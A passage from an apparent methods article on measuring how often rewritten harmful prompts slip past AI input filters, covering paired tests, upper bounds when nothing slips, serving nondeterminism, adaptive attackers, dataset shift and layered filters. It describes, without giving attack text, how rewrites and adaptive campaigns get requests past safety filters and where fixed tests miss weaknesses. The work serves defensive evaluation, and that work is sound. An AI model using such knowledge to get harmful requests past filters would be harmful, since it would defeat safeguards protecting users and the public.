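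where r is the correlation between their scores on the same questions. In a filter grid, the tester would use the prompts' slip shares as the scores. Suppose an old and a new filter both have a standard error of 2.7 points, as in the example, and r is 0.5. The margin for the difference between their bypass rates is then about 5.4 points. Treating the two results as unrelated would give 7.6 points, and might hide a real improvement of six or seven points.

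### Testing each relation against the original wording

R4 produced 12 slips, while the original wordings produced 4. For each relation, the table below shows how many prompts changed from blocked to slipped and how many changed the other way.

| Relation | Slips | New slips | Recovered | Exact p-value | After Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
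| R3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| R5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| R6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose decision changed. If a relation had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Under R4, all eight changes were new slips. The probability that eight tosses all land the same way, heads or tails, is

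2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

Each prompt contributes one pair of decisions to this test, so clustering within prompts doesn't affect it.

But the tester made six comparisons, which makes a small p-value more likely to appear by luck. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on. It raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match, and caps values at 1. For R4, this gives 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If the tester had planned 20 relations, the same eight slips would have a corrected p-value of 0.16. A tester who picked R4 out of the results and reported only the uncorrected 0.008 would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison so that users can't limit it to the ones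 they want to report.

The other five p-values don't show that those relations are harmless. After correction for six comparisons, even seven new slips and no recoveries would give a p-value of 0.09. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with 370 requests. In their median comparison, only 26 requests changed, and their tests had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 78% of the changes went in one direction.

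*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test and finds that the exact version is also somewhat conservative. It recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For R4, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.004, or 0.023 after correction. Either version is defensible, but the tester should name one in the plan, since a result close to 0.05 can depend on the choice.

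A tester may also want to know whether rewriting in general makes the filter miss more. The correct unit is again the prompt. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the original result (1 for a slip, 0 for a block) from the share of its six follow-ups that slipped. These 50 differences average 4 percentage points, with a margin of about 4.2, so the grid doesn't establish that rewriting raises the average slip rate, though it does provide some evidence that R4 raises it. McNemar's test on the table's totals (20 new slips and eight recoveries) gives a p-value of 0.036, but that figure is unreliable because the test counts each original decision as six separate decisions.

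Testing the union rate against the base slip rate is pointless because the union includes the original wording and so can never be lower. Zhou and colleagues call such a test degenerate and instead report the share of requests that failed only after rewriting, with a Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. In the invented grid, that share is 16 in 50, or 32%, with an interval of about 21% to 46%.

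### When nothing slips

Suppose another filter blocks all 50 originals and all 300 follow-ups. With p = 0, the formula for the margin of error gives ± 0, which is not a useful measure of the uncertainty. The bootstrap fails too, because every resample also contains no slips.

The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no slips in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

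p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is 1.0%. The "rule of three", 3/n, gives almost the same answer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which discusses medical trials without adverse events, recommends the full formula because it also works for confidence levels other than 95%.

But the bound of 1.0% again treats the cells as independent. With n = 50, one trial for each base prompt, the bound is 5.8%. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case that justifies using 50, in which all the patients in a medical practice are identical and measuring more than one has no advantage. Likewise, if a filter always treated the six versions of a request alike, 300 cells would contain no more information than 50.

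The 5.8% bound also holds if the versions differ. None of the 50 prompts slipped in any form, so 5.8% is an upper bound on the union rate, provided the prompts are a random sample of the requests in question. The bypass rate can't exceed the union rate, because a prompt that never slips adds nothing to either. The tester can therefore report 5.8% as a bound on both without assuming anything about ρ.

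A tester who knows something about ρ can calculate a tighter bound for the bypass rate. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that represents the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the slip probability vary from prompt to prompt. With a ρ of 0.22, the beta-binomial gives a bound of about 1.5%. However, a grid without slips contains no information about ρ, so the 0.22 has to come from another test, and the correlation may be different for a stronger filter. Testers can reasonably report the 5.8% first and then the 1.5% with its assumption. Lowering the assumption-free bound to 1% would take about 300 base prompts rather than 300 cells.

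These bounds don't apply to the 30 prompts in the main example that never slipped. The tester could identify them only by looking at the results, and any filter would show no slips in a group chosen that way.

### Repeated runs for filters that vary

If a filter always gives the same decision on the same text, repeating the grid adds no information. Five identical runs would turn 300 decisions into 1,500, and a calculation that wrongly treated them as independent would shrink the margin from 3.7 points to 1.6. The correct margin would still be 5.4 points, because the grid would still contain only 50 base prompts.

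Some filters do vary, including any that use a language model to write out a verdict with random sampling. The variance of the average then has two parts. If each of n questions gets K runs, Miller gives it as

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but the cut can never exceed two thirds, however many runs are added. The tester should therefore average the runs of each cell, average the cells of each prompt, and calculate the standard error from the 50 prompt averages.

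Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. This changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions. A filter test should use the live service's settings, even if the decisions then vary.

The number of runs matters more for individual cells than for the average. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated a language model's evaluation of the same answers, the overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome. In a filter grid, such changes could leave the bypass rate almost the same while altering the union rate and the list of prompts to repair. As a rough guide to how many runs are enough, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three per prompt. It found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result of 20 runs, at various seeds and temperatures, for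 92.5% of prompts. These results concern a model's refusals, so a tester should run a small pilot to see how much the filter varies.

Repeats also raise the union rate if the tester counts a cell as a slip whenever any run slips. To separate this from the effect of rewriting, the tester can send each original prompt as many times as they send all its follow-ups combined, and count the new slips. Zhou and colleagues ran this check and found no new failures in 370 requests, with a 95% interval of 0 to 1.0%. If the 46 blocked originals in the invented grid produced five new slips through repetition alone, the 16 new slips after rewriting would be much weaker evidence that rewriting has an effect.

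Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical decisions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a language-model judge with a fixed version and zero temperature still changed its verdict on close calls. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) retested 55 cases in which batching had seemed to change a model's safety result or another score. Of these, 22 changed label again with standard serving software, and none did with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. The researchers chose cases that had already changed once, so 22 in 55 isn't a general failure rate.

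Classifiers that don't generate text can also score the same text differently when serving conditions change. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and topic, and ran each under many serving conditions. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced the scores exactly. At full numerical precision, changing the batch size alone changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. At a lower precision that many services use to save time, it moved a prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points.

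Padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long, had the largest effect. It changed the label in about one in five comparisons for two kinds of classifier built on GPT-2 and in none for the two kinds built on BERT; both are older language models. The GPT-2 classifiers had the filler on the left, which shifted the position numbers of the real words and so slightly changed the input. No labels changed for two newer models that handle positions or padding differently. Kasa and colleagues didn't test safety filters.

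A filter can therefore give the same decision in 20 consecutive runs on a quiet test server and a different one under live traffic. If the tester suspects this, repeating the grid at different times or with different batch sizes is better than resending the same request under identical conditions. To save work, the tester can rerun only the cells with scores close to the threshold, if the filter returns scores. Kasa and colleagues tried a version of this on changes caused by rounding, and caught all 44 label changes in a held-out set by recalculating the 22% of predictions with the smallest margins. This shortcut doesn't work for changes caused by padding, because those also affected confident predictions.

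## What a fixed grid cannot show

Even a fully reported grid with correct margins of error can miss a filter's worst weakness if none of the chosen prompts and relations exposes it.

### Complete reporting and complete coverage

A grid of 50 base prompts and six relations is complete if the tester reports all 300 cells. A seventh relation could get all 50 prompts past the filter, but the grid wouldn't show this because it has no cells for that relation. Publishing every cell prevents testers from leaving out results, but not from choosing prompts and relations that favor a particular result.

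Nobody can say what share of all possible rewrites a grid covers, because nobody can list them all. HaloGuard, an open input filter that Astroware AI released in July 2026, illustrates the scale. According to its technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers approved more than 60 patterns of disguised wording for the training data and divided their safety policy into 2,940 subcategories. Combining just 60 patterns with every subcategory would take 176,400 prompts, before any changes to formatting or language.

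A published list at least lets readers see which kinds of rewriting are missing. To find out how much the result depends on the list, a second team can write its own relations without seeing the first list or any results, and run them on the same base prompts. If the bypass rate is 12% with one list and 15% with the other, the choice of list probably matters little. If the second rate is 40%, readers shouldn't treat either figure as a general property of the filter. Similar rates are weaker evidence if the teams have the same background, since both may have overlooked the same kinds of rewriting.

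### Attackers who adapt

In a grid, the tester fixes every rewrite before seeing any decision, whereas a determined attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing the previous decision. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks in 2025 to get past twelve recent defences and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

An attacker can try every form in the grid and then others outside it. The union rate is therefore a lower bound on exposure, the share of the tested requests that someone could get past the filter with enough attempts. In the invented grid of 50 prompts, the union rate of 40% means that at least 20 requests can get through, and the true number could be as high as 50.

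This bound assumes that the filter stays the same and that the attacker can keep trying. A provider that suspends accounts after several blocked prompts may keep an attacker's success rate below the union rate. The bound also requires correct labels. Astroware's reviewers examined 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors on public test sets and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts wrongly labelled as harmful. Astroware was judging its own filter by its own policy, so the true share may be lower, but similar labelling errors in a grid could push the union rate above the true exposure.

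To learn about adaptive attackers, the tester needs a separate test in which skilled people or programs respond to the filter's decisions. Kaur counts a whole campaign of this kind as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of

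(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9

If the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on half as many, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign also had an 85% chance of succeeding against an acceptable model, its failure would raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test, since the attack may succeed against both acceptable and unsafe models.

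A campaign is hard to repeat exactly, but the tester can run the same grid on every new version of the filter. Using both tests is better than replacing one with the other.

### Training on the test's rewrites

HaloGuard's developers built part of its training data as a grid. For each subcategory, their software combines a pattern of disguised wording, a mechanical change to the text and a framing. They can count the examples in each cell and generate more where there are too few. They apply the same disguises to matched harmless prompts so that the filter can't learn to treat an unusual form as a sign of harm. In the source data, 74,419 records have disguised wording, 210,396 have a mechanical change, and 25,558 have both. The filter has probably seen many kinds of rewriting but only a fraction of the possible combinations.

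A metamorphic test combines requests with rewrites in much the same way. If its relations resemble those in the training grid, a low bypass rate shows that the filter has learned to handle them. This is an improvement, and training on rewrites is a sensible way to achieve it. But the result is little evidence of how the filter would handle a kind of rewriting the developers didn't think of.

Astroware's own test set has this limit. The developers keep each concept together with its rewrites, translations and harmless counterpart, and put the whole group in either the training data or the test data. This prevents the filter from scoring well by recognising a request it saw in training. But the split doesn't separate the kinds of rewriting, so the test data can contain new requests rewritten in ways the filter saw in training.

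A filter can also be trained on a relation after the test that used it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that updates a filter sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. When the company's security team confirms a new way past the filter, the team gives the system at least 30 examples. A language model works out the rewriting rules behind them, and the system applies these rules to other requests, harmful and harmless, across ten categories of harm. Each update adds about 4,000 training examples. A tester who reports 30 slips from one relation could therefore supply enough examples to train the filter on that relation in general.

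Developers can measure the effect of familiarity by holding out whole classes of relations. With five classes, they would train the filter on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each class had been left out once. One training run of the smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours on two graphics processors, so all five runs would take about 40 hours.

An outside tester can't retrain the filter but can write some relations after its release and keep them private. Suppose the bypass rate is 3% with published relations and 25% with private ones. The private relations may be harder, so the tester should run both sets on a second filter whose developers haven't trained it on either. If the second filter shows a similar gap, training on the published relations is probably not the main reason for the first filter's gap.

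### Base prompts from an unfamiliar source

A filter's familiarity with a source of prompts can have a similar effect. Young's comparison of public and new prompts couldn't isolate this effect. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested it more directly by training classifiers with and without particular datasets.

Fomin collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out a whole dataset at a time. In ordinary cross-validation, the tester splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others, so the training and test prompts are different but come from the same datasets.

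The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across the four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

The results for single datasets were less predictable. When Fomin left out a dataset of attacks on AI agents, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its prompts, and the one built on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Both had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation.

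One possible reason is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise the datasets. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source was enough to give the right answer. Another classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, since removing the features that seemed tied to particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the source also failed to close the gap, with effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

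These were research classifiers that read a model's activations, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a commercial filter that reads text. Fomin points out that the experiment measured a change of dataset, not resistance to attackers. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a bypass rate from one collection of prompts holds for another.

A tester can draw base prompts from several sources and report the rate for each. If the rates are 5%, 8% and 30%, the next source could easily produce a very different rate. The sources have to be independent, and it isn't always obvious whether they are. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set, as an unfamiliar test because it comes from a different pool of English prompts, WildGuardMix. But *HaloGuard 1.0* also lists 49,550 WildGuard prompts among the material that guided its synthetic data. The filter was apparently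 developed using prompts from the same source as the test, though the test prompts themselves may well be new to it.

### Test prompts and user traffic

A bypass rate is also not a rate of harm in use. The number of harmful prompts that get past a filter in a day is

N × h × b

where N is the number of prompts, h is the share that are harmful, and b is the share of those that get through. With a million prompts, h = 0.1% and b = 12%, 120 harmful prompts get through. With h = 1%, the number is 1,200. The grid contains no information about h, and its bypass rate equals b only if its prompts and relations resemble those of real users.

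There is evidence that test prompts often don't resemble what users write. Kaur compared the public prompt sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the test prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Part of this gap is expected, since most users ask for nothing harmful. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to find out.

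Even a perfect result on test prompts sets no limit on failures in use unless we assume something about how the test prompts relate to real traffic. Kaur argues that a system may fail on a type of request that is almost absent from the test but common in traffic. A tester could run any number of prompts like those already in the test without finding the failure.

A provider with permission to review conversations can check its traffic by having people read a random sample of the prompts that the filter passed. This works for common failures but can miss rare ones. If only one passed prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

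Sangfor's system searches its traffic in a more targeted way. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are more unusual than 99% of the training data, groups similar ones together, and refers a group to the security team once it has at least 30 members. Ming and colleagues use the system to find kinds of harm that the filter has never learned. The system can't estimate a bypass rate, because it selects unusual conversations, and it misses any slip that never joins a group of that size.

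### Failures too rare for the grid

Some harms are serious enough that a failure rate of one in a thousand matters. If a filter lets through 0.1% of a certain kind of request, the probability that 520 independent prompts show no failure is

(1 − 0.001)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59

Kaur uses 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench. If a filter fails on 0.1% of prompts, a tester using 520 would still see no failures 59% of the time. Bringing this probability below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the failure rate is 0.01%.

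Kaur's paper is a preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, about harmful outputs from language models. Its figures don't depend on either fact, because they follow from a standard probability formula. Kaur doesn't claim the mathematics is new and traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The 3,000 prompts have to be independent, so 500 base prompts with six relations each may not be enough. The tester would need more base prompts, and people would have to write or check each one.

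A clean result is still good evidence against common failures, and the tester can state in advance how rare a failure the grid could detect. Choosing harder prompts may expose a weakness with fewer trials, because the filter fails on them more often, but the resulting failure rate would be a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary harmful requests. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger test sets.

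### Conversations, new versions and combined defences

The grids described so far contain only single prompts. In a conversation, each message may be harmless while the whole exchange amounts to a forbidden request. An AI agent may also combine a harmless prompt with a document or a tool's output that makes the result harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists both as limits of a filter that reads only the user's input.

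A filter can read a long conversation in overlapping sections and flag it if any section looks harmful. HaloGuard splits a text of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) into about four sections. Each extra section adds a chance of a false alarm. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts in public English tests. If it made independent errors at that rate on each section, it would wrongly flag 16% of harmless four-section conversations. The real figure is probably lower, because sections of one conversation resemble one another, but a test with short prompts can't measure it. Testers can instead build a grid from whole conversations, with harmless conversations of the same length as controls.

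New filter versions are a problem even for a well-designed grid. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's filter can adapt to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Over two months starting in April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone having to take over. If a tester gives a developer that adapts this quickly 60 to 90 days' notice before publication, the published results will probably describe an outdated filter.

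An update can change which prompts a filter misses while barely changing its average performance. *UniGuard* (2026) retrained a small open filter to apply written policies and check records of AI agents' actions. The filter's average F1 on eight standard benchmarks fell by only 0.35 points, but that average doesn't show whether its failures changed. If a new version catches 20 prompts that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught, the bypass rate is unchanged but attackers have 20 new openings. The tester should therefore rerun the grid on each version, compare the results cell by cell, and include some new prompts and relations each time.

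Most filters are also only one layer of protection. A single filter's bypass rate can be a poor guide to how well several filters work together, because they may miss different prompts. Fomin tested two open filters, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, on several kinds of malicious prompt. PromptGuard 2 caught only 36.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for LlamaGuard. But it caught 100% of attempts to extract a system's hidden information, compared with 15.2% for LlamaGuard.

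The miss rates of filters tested separately aren't enough to calculate the miss rate of the filters used together. On jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training, PromptGuard 2 missed 51.5% and LlamaGuard missed 71.1%. If a prompt had to get past both, between 22.6% and 51.5% would get through, depending on how much the misses overlapped. Multiplying the two rates gives 36.6%, but this is correct only if the misses are independent. To measure the combined rate, the tester has to run the same cells through all the filters and record each decision. The tester has to do the same with the controls, because a second filter can also block harmless prompts that the first one passes.

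### Formal guarantees

A grid tests a finite list of prompts, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to obtain such proofs for filters that end in a simple scoring step.

These filters first convert a text into a long list of numbers, x. The last step multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1. A higher z always gives a higher score. Kezins and colleagues run known harmful texts through the filter and draw a box around the resulting lists, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

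z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight of number i. If even this total gives a score above the threshold, the filter must flag every point in the box.

Suppose x has two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The lowest score is then 0.73, so the whole box is safe at a threshold of 0.5. If the second number can be as high as 3, the lowest total is −1 and the lowest score is 0.27, so the proof fails.

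Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. The proof failed for all three, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones, and at both thresholds they tried. No box containing a missed text can pass, and some of the texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have been enough to reveal those failures.

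They also tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful texts' numbers and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the published accuracy figures imply that it also raised the number of harmless texts wrongly blocked from 6 to 59 in every 100. Benign controls are therefore as necessary here as in a grid.

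Even a successful proof would cover only the last step of the filter, so it wouldn't show that a rewritten request will produce numbers inside the box. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts from the same dataset, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. The experiment covered only toxic language, and a proof guarantees nothing about kinds of harm missing from the original texts. The method also requires access to the filter's internal numbers, which customers of a commercial filter rarely have. When a proof fails, Kezins and colleagues can't convert the failing point back into text, so the developer learns that the box has a gap but not whether any real prompt falls into it.
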